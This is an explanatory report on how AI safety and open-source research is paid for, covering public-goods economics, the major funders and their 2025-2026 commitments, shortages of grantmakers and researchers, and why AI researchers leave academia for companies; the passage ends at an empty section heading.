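# Paying for public-good AI safety and open-source research: salaries, grants, prizes and company jobs

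## Why markets underpay for this work, and who pays instead

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and what it tends to do), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and security. Much of this research uses open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. Most people who benefit from safety research or open-source software never pay for it, so most of the money has to come from foundations, rich individuals, governments and the AI companies.

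In 2024, Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field. In 2025, it committed $351 million. The organisation is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which is also the source of the earlier figures.

### Ten firms and one test suite

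Economists call something a public good when many people can use it without using it up and its producer can't easily exclude those who don't pay. A published method for detecting when a language model is lying fits this definition. One laboratory's use of the method leaves no less of it for others, and once the paper is out, nobody can stop another laboratory from using it. Free-riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. It doesn't require bad faith, since a laboratory that can use the method either way saves money by not contributing.

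Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $100,000 to build and is worth $30,000 to each of ten firms. Together the firms value it at $300,000, so building it would leave them $200,000 better off. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose $70,000, so no firm will do that.

If all ten firms split the bill, each pays $10,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead. If one declines, the other nine would pay about $11,100 each. That is still much less than the $30,000 the suite is worth to each of them, so they may well go ahead, and the firm that declined would get the suite for free and come out $30,000 ahead. Every firm can see this, and the temptation to leave lasts until four remain, each paying $25,000 for a gain of $5,000. If one of those four left, the other three would owe about $33,300 each, more than the suite is worth to them, and the project would fail. The four could in principle hold together,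 since each knows that its exit would end the project. But all ten firms would rather be among the six that don't pay, and a gain of $5,000 doesn't justify much negotiation.

A vendor could get round this by keeping the suite private and selling access at, say, $25,000 a firm. That works for some products, but the suite would no longer be a public good, and outsiders couldn't check the tests or build on them. The firms could also sign a contract under which each pays only if the others do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), took a somewhat similar approach when it set up a shared AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in October 2023.

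A contract among firms won't fund everything worth funding, because firms count only their own gains. Suppose a more thorough suite costs $500,000, is worth $300,000 to the ten firms together, and would spare the public $1 million of harm. The firms would turn it down even if they acted as one. Someone who counts the public's gain has to pay for it, which in practice means a government or a philanthropist.

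### A matter of degree

Little of this work is a pure public good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they prefer. This is alignment research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, so companies don't need grants to do more of it.

AI companies put less money into safety work that extends beyond their own models. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, published in June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies invest substantial resources in the safety of their models, but he says the field also needs independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that models are safe in use, and alignment science that advances the whole field. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and runs the AI resilience programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that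 controls the company, so his claim that companies already spend a lot should be discounted somewhat. His admission that their spending leaves gaps is more credible because it runs against his interest. He describes the same pattern in cybersecurity, where less wealthy institutions that society depends on can't afford the protection that large companies buy for their own systems.

The gaps he lists are things whose producer captures little of the benefit. An independent evaluation is worth most to users, regulators and rival companies, none of whom ordered it. A finding that counts against a product can harm the product's maker. If a company discovers a fault that its competitors' models share, publishing it saves the competitors work and brings the company bad press. The builder of a shared tool captures some of the benefit by using it, and may also gain goodwill, recruits and occasional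 bug fixes, but earns no money from the other people who use it.

A company that relies on an open-source library will pay an engineer to fix a fault that breaks its own product. It has much less reason to pay the maintainer, who reviews changes, fixes faults and issues releases for the whole project, however much the software is worth to all its users combined. Published research is somewhat better supported than its lack of a price would suggest, because authors earn reputation and jobs from it and universities pay them to produce it. But reputation rewards some useful work poorly. A careful check of somebody else's result may save ten laboratories a month each and do almost nothing for the career of the person who ran it.

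Donors therefore need a stricter test than whether a project is safety work, because a donor who funds something a company would have done anyway mostly saves the company money. The part of a result that would not have happened without the funding is called its additionality. By this reasoning, additionality should tend to be higher when the producer can earn less from the work.

### Ways to pay

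Methods of payment differ in who carries the risk of failure, who chooses the topic and when the money arrives. The timing largely determines who carries the risk, because people paid before the result is known get the money even if the work fails.

A salaried researcher is paid every month whether or not the experiments work. The employer carries the risk of failure and has the final say on what to research. A grant is paid before the work is done and gives the funder no claim on profits. The funder also carries the risk of failure, but the researcher risks not having the grant renewed.

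Funders differ in who chooses the topic of a grant. In a request for proposals, the funder names the topics and invites applications. By contrast, the GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German technology investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, backs people rather than set projects, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a grantmaking platform. In regranting, the funder gives a budget to chosen individuals or organisations, who decide which grants to make from it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among others, has around 40 regrantors, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Grants also vary widely in size. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes grants from $100 upwards, while Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by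 Geoffrey Irving.

A prize pays after the work is done. The funder sets a goal and promises money to whoever meets it or submits the best entry. Entrants choose their own approach, and those who don't win are not paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier companies. The inspections would target dangers that arise before a model's release, such as a model getting out of its test environment. The fund will also consider ordinary grants to help prospective inspections get going, which makes sense because a prize provides no money until someone wins it. A bounty is a fixed payment for one defined task, such as reporting a security fault. The worker again carries the risk, though usually over days rather than years, and has little say in choosing the task.

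In retroactive funding, a funder pays for useful work after it is finished, having promised nothing beforehand. The researcher chooses the topic and bears all the risk. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, makes retroactive payments as well as grants. In its first grant round of 2026, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has separately paid $75,000 for existing work, according to Manifund. A funder that pays retroactively takes on less uncertainty, but the money reaches only people who could afford to do the work unpaid, and it prompts new work only if researchers come to expect more such payments.

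Companies often give compute (processing time on AI chips) or staff time instead of cash. In October 2026 Nvidia committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. A month earlier, Mercor, which runs a platform of paid experts, put up $5 million for researchers' hours, access to models and its own experts' time. The donor carries the risk in these arrangements and supplies the resource as the work proceeds. The resource limits which topics researchers can choose, because compute cannot be used to pay a salary and is not much use to someone studying liability law. A stated value can also make the gift look larger than it is, because the compute may cost the donor far less to supply than a buyer would pay.

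Some safety work can be sold, so an investor can fund it instead of a donor. Coefficient also makes such investments, but by default it gives the shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a global health charity, so that it has no financial stake in those companies while funding AI policy work.

### Who pays as of late 2026

The table below gives the best public figures for the main funders outside the companies. The figures are of several kinds, so each cell is labeled with its kind.

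| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $351m committed | Over $1bn, on track to commit | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that controls OpenAI | $0 for AI safety | $250m, estimate | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | Over $60m directed | $200m, target | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
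| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m given | Up to $100m planned, all causes | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | British nonprofit pooling over a dozen donors | No annual figure | About $100m planned | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | $34m recommended | $63m recommended in the main round | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
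| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m awarded | $20m, estimate | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| AI Forge | US government programme for university research, run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation | No figure | About $1.5m per award; no total | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Pooled fund of the UK government's AI Security Institute | No annual figure | Over £27m in all, not split by year | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |

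None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, or any new wealth from the companies' expected stock listings.

The OpenAI Foundation has the widest gap between money promised and money paid. Its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience but gave no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted. The $1 billion in that headline was announced in March 2026 to cover the following year, though OpenAI said only that the Foundation "expects to invest" at least that much. By late September it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million,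 according to figures Manifund takes from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy. A Chinese news brief of 4 December, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026), relays a later count of $1 billion approved in eight months and several hundred million paid.

That money covers all programmes, and most of it is not for AI safety research. In June, Zaremba said the AI resilience grants then being finalised came to over $130 million, but his definition of resilience also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November, so the $250 million in the table is an informed guess.

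The filing shows about $41 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for 2025. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) attributes $40.5 million of that to grants to 208 community organisations, which is why the safety figure for that year is zero. In 2024, the nonprofit paid out about $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) singles out two AI safety grants from that year, which together came to less than $2 million.

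Coefficient's billion is firmer, though outsiders can check only part of it. Its public database listed about $287 million of 2026 grants in the two relevant funds by the autumn, while Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. The database omits at least three awards that Coefficient has announced, worth some $240 million in total. These are the one to Resolution, one to the research laboratory Redwood Research, and one for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. Adding them brings the visible total to a little over half a billion dollars. Many of these commitments run for years, so a good part of what Coefficient commits in 2026 will pay salaries in 2027 and 2028. Redwood's $70 million covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI covers three, or about $23 million a year.

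Forecasts of how much funders will give can change a lot in either direction. An August copy of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed Longview as giving $350 million in 2026. The November edition lists $200 million, a figure from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated its main round at $14 million to $28 million, then recommended more than twice the top of that range. A recommendation doesn't guarantee payment, and the fund publicly withdrew one in October. By the start of November, Schmidt Sciences had not named winners for any of its three 2026 calls.

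Adding up funding announcements can also count the same money more than once. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported over $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main backers included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, so anyone who adds FAR.AI's total to the funders' totals counts much of that money twice. In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which administered the Forum's fund at the time, and the two funds are almost certainly the same. Any of that $1 million that reached FAR.AI would be counted three times, in OpenAI's giving, the Forum's fund and FAR.AI's total.

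Funders with different names can also share donors. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient and provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round; Tallinn provided the other $34 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a newer grant process that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Different people judge the applications at each of the three, so they are partly independent, but their money comes largely from the same few donors.

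For the field as a whole, this double counting matters less than the uncertainty of the forecasts. Manifund's full list, which includes several smaller funders not in the table and uses a broader count of Coefficient's 2025 grants, totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund thinks double counting makes little difference, and the examples it names, such as Coefficient's support for BlueDot, are small next to those totals. Coefficient's share of the list falls from about 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026, but this depends on the other funders giving as much as expected.

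## Finding out what is short: money, researchers or people to judge proposals

According to Manifund's figures, funders outside the companies expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. That will buy three times as much research only if enough researchers, supervisors, computing time and people to judge proposals are available at 2025 prices. If any of these is scarce, some of the new money will push up its price or go unspent. Funders therefore need to know what is scarce before they decide what to pay for.

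### How a bigger budget becomes higher pay

Goolsbee (1998) argues in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that part of the American government's spending on research and development (R&D) raises scientists' pay instead of producing more research. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists changes slowly, since a lawyer can't become an electrical engineer in a few months. When the government pays for more research than the existing scientists can do, employers compete for the same people and wages go up.

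Goolsbee checked this against survey data on scientists' wages. Government R&D raised them significantly, most of all in defence-related jobs such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a plain-language account of the study. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Firms that get no government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford fewer researchers. In AI safety, if a rich funder's grantees raise their salaries, a small nonprofit with other backers could also end up able to afford fewer researchers.

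A formula shows how much of a budget can be lost this way. Supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by one per cent. Suppose a field spends its whole budget S on N researchers who are each paid w, so S = wN.

- The number of researchers grows in proportion to w^e, so pay has to grow in proportion to N^(1/e) to attract them.
- The budget is pay times researchers, so it grows in proportion to N^(1 + 1/e).
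- Turned round, the number of researchers grows in proportion to S^(e/(1+e)).

Suppose a field has 100 researchers on $200,000 each, a budget of $20 million. If e is 0.5, doubling that budget adds 26 researchers and raises pay to about $317,000. If e is 2, it adds 59 researchers and raises pay to about $252,000.

Those two elasticities are only illustrations. There seems to be no estimate for AI safety researchers, and the evidence from other research jobs is mixed. Under the formula, Goolsbee's 30 to 50 per cent would imply an elasticity of roughly 2 to 3.3 if all R&D spending went on pay, and a lower one if some of it bought equipment. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of firms' research wages. When the covered share rose by 10 per cent, research pay rose by about 2 per cent in the short run and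 2.4 per cent in the long run. This is an effect on pay, not a supply elasticity, so it can't go straight into the formula, but like Goolsbee's result it suggests that some of the extra funding goes into higher pay.

Thomson and Jensen (2013), in *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment*, found evidence from 25 OECD countries that higher wages did not absorb research subsidies. Subsidies that lowered the cost of research raised research employment by a slightly larger percentage than earlier studies had found for research spending. If wages had absorbed the money, employment should have risen by a smaller percentage than spending.

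A single organisation can easily misjudge how much higher pay would increase the number of people working in its field. It can usually find more staff by paying more, because it can hire them from another safety group, but that adds nobody to the field. However, AI safety is small compared with the wider market for machine-learning engineers, so in principle it could draw in many outsiders without raising pay in that market.

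*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The 2025 count is probably low, since one reader thought it missed dozens of organisations, and it predates the 2026 funding. The technical workforce had been growing by about 26 per cent a year, far more slowly than budgets are growing now. If the whole budget increase from 2025 to 2026 were spent on pay within the year, the formula would give 48 per cent more people with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 120 per cent more with an elasticity of 2. Many of the grants run for several years, which gives the workforce some time to catch up.

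### Too few grantmakers?

Coefficient's staff have argued that the scarcest people are grantmakers, who investigate proposals and recommend which to fund. While recruiting for its AI teams in May 2026, they said a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that each unfilled position usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. They had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. Their claim needs other support, because recruiters have an incentive to tell candidates that the job matters.

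Some of that support comes from other funders. Manifund could find only three publicly named staff on the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team, and the foundation was advertising 15 jobs across its programmes. One of its recruits, Michael Belinsky, had led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, which had not named a successor by November. In December, Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* described funders with AI wealth trying to hire people from nonprofits at far higher pay than the nonprofits could offer. Goolsbee's mechanism applies here to grantmakers, and this hiring can also take staff from the organisations the grants are meant to support.

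An occasional evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was not persuaded that Coefficient needs more staff to give more money. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. If funding them is easy, he argued, Coefficient could do it without hiring, but if it is hard, SFF is probably doing it badly, because its part-time evaluators spend only a month or two on applications before directing millions of dollars.

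Coefficient's side gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have room for more money. Some grantees want to depend less on Coefficient. Some could use the money well, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar. Others have recently won a grant or are waiting for someone to review a renewal. Only the last two reasons reflect a shortage of grantmakers. Grantees that want to depend less on Coefficient need money from other donors, and projects below the bar would stay below it however many people read their applications.

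Coefficient's better argument was that new staff would let it do more to start new organisations. Deciding that an organisation ought to exist, finding someone to lead it and helping that person start takes much more time per dollar than answering applications. A funder that mainly backs known groups can run on very few people, and the staffing figures fit this. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund that fills urgent gaps, has about one full-time worker and may give $40 million. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams, or about $23 million per person if Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026.

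By September, Coefficient Giving had cut its procedures so that a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. It still called staff time the main limit on its impact, but its careers page listed no open roles on 15 October. It may have filled its posts or been between hiring rounds, so we can't tell from the page whether the shortage has eased.

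### Founders, senior researchers and mentors

If a grantmaker spends most of its time finding founders, then founders are scarce too. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and thinks many employees of frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a standing call for founders of AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, the funding ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient Giving is offering that much money and has published a list of projects it wants, so it is probably short of people to lead them, though the list also reflects its own view of what the field needs.

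Experienced researchers are also hard to keep. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that government AI safety institutes had struggled to retain staff. He said this while arguing for more philanthropy. The institutes' difficulty also matters to donors, because their grantees may be hiring the same people.

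There are many more beginners. By one unofficial estimate, AI safety research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Unless the field grows very quickly, it can't hire most of the fellows at once.

It is less clear that a shortage of mentors holds beginners back. Coefficient's staff described such a shortage in their own office, where they could hire only so many junior grantmakers before they needed more managers. But many fellowships reportedly take fewer people than they have room for. If those empty places come with a supervisor, the selection standard is the limit, and paying for more mentors would leave more places empty.

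### Compute

An organization with money can buy compute more easily than it can hire a senior researcher, so a compute shortage is often a money shortage. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, which suggests some had been planning smaller experiments than their research needed.

How much a shortage of researchers matters depends on whether compute can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A value well above 1 means that a laboratory can easily use more of one in place of the other, while a value near zero means that it needs both in nearly fixed proportions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity for AI companies at 2.77 in one version of its analysis and 0.13 in another. If the first figure is right, a safety group that can't hire could buy compute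 instead, but if the second is right, the extra compute would do little without more people. These estimates are too far apart to guide grant decisions, and they come from companies whose experiments may differ considerably from a nonprofit's.

### Small applicants still run out of money

These staff shortages don't mean that everyone has enough money. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new funding scheme housed at Manifund, gave out $1 million. It funded 33 of 581 applications, just under 6 per cent, with an average grant of about $30,000.

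Reviewers endorsed 91 of the applications, so at least 58 projects that a reviewer thought worth funding got nothing from the round. Without that count, the low acceptance rate wouldn't show a lack of money, because most of the applications could have been poor. Funding those 58 projects at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million, which is very small next to Coefficient's budget. The Corrigibility Research Fund's low acceptance rate is weaker evidence of a lack of money, because the fund has published no comparable count of endorsements.

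The Long-Term Future Fund, a long-standing source of small grants, had also shrunk sharply. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million, but its public database shows only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. It closed in August 2026 and a successor replaced it. BlueDot has more than replaced the lost money, with about $9 million in grants by November 2026, nearly all of it that year. It decides on rapid grants in five days on average. Applicants whose projects fit BlueDot's programmes may now find money easily, but those with unusual projects still struggle.

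### The $40 billion and the two listings

Far more money may be coming. Berger told Smith that AI wealth could bring "$40-ish billion" a year into American philanthropy. The figure rests on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10 per cent of that each year, they would give $37 billion. Stan (2026) noted in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a modelled projection and that nobody has committed the money. It also covers every cause, so AI safety would get only part of it.

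Berger's organisation stands to advise many of these donors, but in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* he cautioned that the estimate depends on the value of two volatile companies and that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single number suggests. In the same conversation Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion a year. He also said the estimate could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have good reason to spend quickly.

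Only one of the listings, Anthropic's, has happened. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its shares closed that day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Most of that wealth can't be turned into cash yet. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell and the co-founders up to a year, although other employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares from the first day. The wait may therefore last until about May 2027 for many donors and about November 2027 for the founders.

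OpenAI has delayed its listing, and its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). EconoTimes also reported that OpenAI had cut its target valuation for private fundraising from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected. Berger attributes roughly half of the expected money to the OpenAI Foundation, so a lower valuation matters a good deal.

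Even a fraction of $40 billion would make people scarcer relative to money. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised the American government for subsidising firms' demand for scientists without considering whether universities could train enough of them. Van Reenen (2021), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, argued that increasing the supply of potential inventors can raise innovation and lower its cost. This is a reason for an AI safety funder with cash today to pay for training and management before the new donors arrive, provided the people it trains can find work.

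### Signs of each shortage

Different parts of the field can be short of different things, so a funder should look at its own applicants and grantees first.

| What is short | What the funder would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The fund runs out before it reaches projects that reviewers endorsed | Nearly all rejected projects fell below the bar, or money remained at the end |
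| Grantmakers | Good proposals wait for months while the budget goes unspent | Quick decisions, with little left to fund |
| Senior researchers | Grantees have money for posts but can't fill them, and pay rises faster than headcount | Grantees turn away experienced, qualified candidates |
| Founders | Money is available for a specific project and nobody suitable offers to lead it | Capable people propose the project but can't get start-up funding |
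| Mentors | Strong trainees can't find a supervisor | Programmes leave supervised places empty |
| Compute | Fully staffed projects shrink or delay their experiments | Grantees leave compute budgets unspent |

A vacancy may stay open because the salary is too low, the employer wants rare experience, or nobody has had time to interview. To help identify the reason, the employer can report how many candidates it rejected, how many declined an offer and what those who declined chose instead. If most of them took better-paid jobs, more money might help. If hardly anyone qualified, a higher salary will mostly help this employer outbid another.

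A funder can also run a small trial. It could give a few grantees extra money without saying how to spend it, then check after six months what they bought and where any new staff came from. If most of the new staff came from other safety groups, the money has added few researchers to the field.

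## Whether pay decides where AI developers work

A safety group that can't fill a post has to decide whether to raise the salary or change something else about the job. Researchers have been moving for years from universities to AI companies, which pay far more. The companies also offer more computing power, more prestige and more say over how AI develops, so it is hard to tell whether a researcher moved for the pay or for one of these.

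### From $50,000 to $30 million

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of what AI researchers earn per year. A postdoc, who does research on a short contract after finishing a doctorate, makes about $50,000, and a tenure-track professor makes more. Most researchers at frontier companies make around $1 million, and a few stars make more than $30 million, about 600 times as much as a postdoc.

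The estimates are less reliable for the higher-paid groups. The postdoc figure comes from National Science Foundation data, and the professor figure comes from a 2024 survey of computer scientists. For ordinary company researchers, Epoch AI used pay for two middle grades at OpenAI, taken from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay figures from employees. For stars it had only news reports, which tend to cover the largest packages. Much of the pay at these companies also comes as shares, whose value can change a lot before the owner can sell them.

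### Why a small edge can be worth millions

The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in pay. A star can earn 30 times as much as their colleagues without being 30 times better. This happens when one person's work can reach a very large market and an employer can't replace that person with several slightly weaker people.

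Suppose one researcher's ideas would earn an AI company with a billion users ten cents more per user each year than another's. Hiring the better researcher would bring in an extra $100 million a year, so the company could pay that person tens of millions more and still profit. At a company with a million users, the same difference would be worth only $100,000 a year. Wages in other jobs follow this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers, who carry one load at a time, is 1.4.

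The company wouldn't pay so much if it could get the same result by hiring more ordinary researchers. Epoch AI gives the example of a company with enough compute for ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three, and a very good researcher from two. The very good researchers all learn the same two things, so hiring more of them adds little, and the company has to pay whatever the star could get elsewhere. If researchers' findings added up instead, three very good researchers would be worth two stars, and no employer would pay a star more than one and a half times as much.

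High pay has other causes too. A company that thinks it is competing for an enormous reward will spend a lot to improve its chances slightly. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, so it can't say how much of the gap each cause explains.

The superstar effect partly helps safety funders, because a nonprofit that can't afford a star may be able to hire someone almost as good. The difference in ability will matter more if the nonprofit can run only a few expensive experiments. The effect also helps explain why nonprofits can't match company pay, since a group that gives its research away has no extra revenue to share with a star.

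All this shows what employers are willing to pay, but not whether researchers go where the pay is highest. Most of the systematic evidence on that is about academics who left for companies.

### The move out of universities

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked 60,701 AI researchers from 2000 to 2020 through the affiliations listed on their papers. About 89 per cent stayed in academia for as long as their papers could be tracked, and 3 per cent had only ever worked in industry. The other 8 per cent, or 4,751 people, moved from academia to industry. Some researchers moved the other way, but more went to industry, especially from elite universities. A quarter of the AI researchers who left one of the five top-ranked institutions for another employer went to industry.

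To find out who was likely to move, Jurowetzki and colleagues used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here it estimates how likely an academic who hasn't yet moved is to leave for a company in a given year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

In this formula, h₀(t) is a baseline rate that everyone shares. Each x is a characteristic of the researcher, such as a citation record, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the rate.

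In a simple version of the model, researchers who published on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, left at a rate 76 per cent higher than similar colleagues (b = 0.568, and exp(0.568) ≈ 1.76). The difference shrank to 19 per cent once the model also accounted for how much people published, how often others cited them and whom they worked with. In that fuller version, researchers at the top of the year's citation ranking left at a rate about 78 per cent higher than otherwise similar researchers at the bottom. People also tended to move early in their careers.

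We would expect this if companies used money to hire the best people in the most profitable field. But deep learning also needs data and computing power that most universities lack, which gave its researchers another reason to move to companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data and acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of company life and its rewards from the need for equipment. The data don't include job offers, so the 89 per cent figure doesn't show that most academics turned down higher pay. The method also misses people who joined a company and stopped publishing.

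Academics who moved to companies also seem to have gained recognition. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each mover with a similar academic who stayed, then compared how their citation rankings changed. The movers gained about five percentile points. In a version that followed the effect over time, the initial gain was larger but shrank by about 0.7 points a year, disappearing after roughly a decade. Companies may have picked people who were about to become more prominent anyway, and matching on past citations can't fully rule this out. Still, an ambitious academic could reasonably have expected a company job to help both income and reputation.

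Professors have more to give up than most academics, since many of them have tenure. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who had joined or founded a company. They found 211 departures between 2004 and 2018, including one in 2004 and 40 each in 2017 and 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of these professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. The true total is probably higher, because in a check of four universities the LinkedIn sample covered about 71 per cent of their AI professors.

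Gofman and Jin think the pay gap makes it virtually impossible for universities to keep their best AI professors. They infer this from press reports of pay in the millions and from the success of professors' startups, which raised $23 million on average in under two years. They didn't have salaries for the 211 professors they studied or records of who had refused offers. They also mention computing power, data and the chance to see one's work widely used as other attractions of company jobs.

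Seventy of the 211 professors kept a university position alongside their company job, so their moves are weak evidence of what they would have given up for higher pay.

The study is better evidence of how the departures affected students. When more tenured AI professors left a university, students who graduated four to six years later founded fewer AI startups. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures was associated with nearly 5 per cent fewer founders and 20 per cent less early funding for their companies. Other technology startups from the same universities showed no such effect, so a general decline there is an unlikely explanation. A safety group that hires a professor away from teaching may also reduce the supply of trained people, although Gofman and Jin counted startup founders, not researchers.

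### When pay and compute rise together

The employers that pay most also tend to offer the most compute, status and influence, so in both studies a move to one of them doesn't show which of the four mattered.

Suppose the attraction of a company job is b × P + c × C, where P is the extra pay, C is the extra compute, and b and c are how much the researcher cares about each. If extra compute is always proportional to extra pay, then C = kP for some constant k, and the attraction is (b + ck) × P. We can then estimate b + ck from data on who moved, but not how much of it is b.

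Matching company salaries will let a nonprofit hire researchers if they care only about pay, but will attract none of them if they care only about compute. Researchers' past job moves are equally consistent with both possibilities.

In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers explains how resources influenced the decision. The most powerful models had become so expensive to build that academics were increasingly building on other people's. Zellers wanted to work on the core models and feared that, even after years spent raising money and setting up a lab, there might no longer be an academic audience for that research. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that some safety research also needs direct access to the newest models, so safety researchers can face the same problem. One person's account doesn't show how common this motive is, and people may prefer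 to give reasons other than money. But if Zellers's account is accurate, a higher university salary alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

To isolate pay, we would need jobs that differ in salary and little else, or jobs that trade salary against something researchers value.

### Several offers to the same scientist

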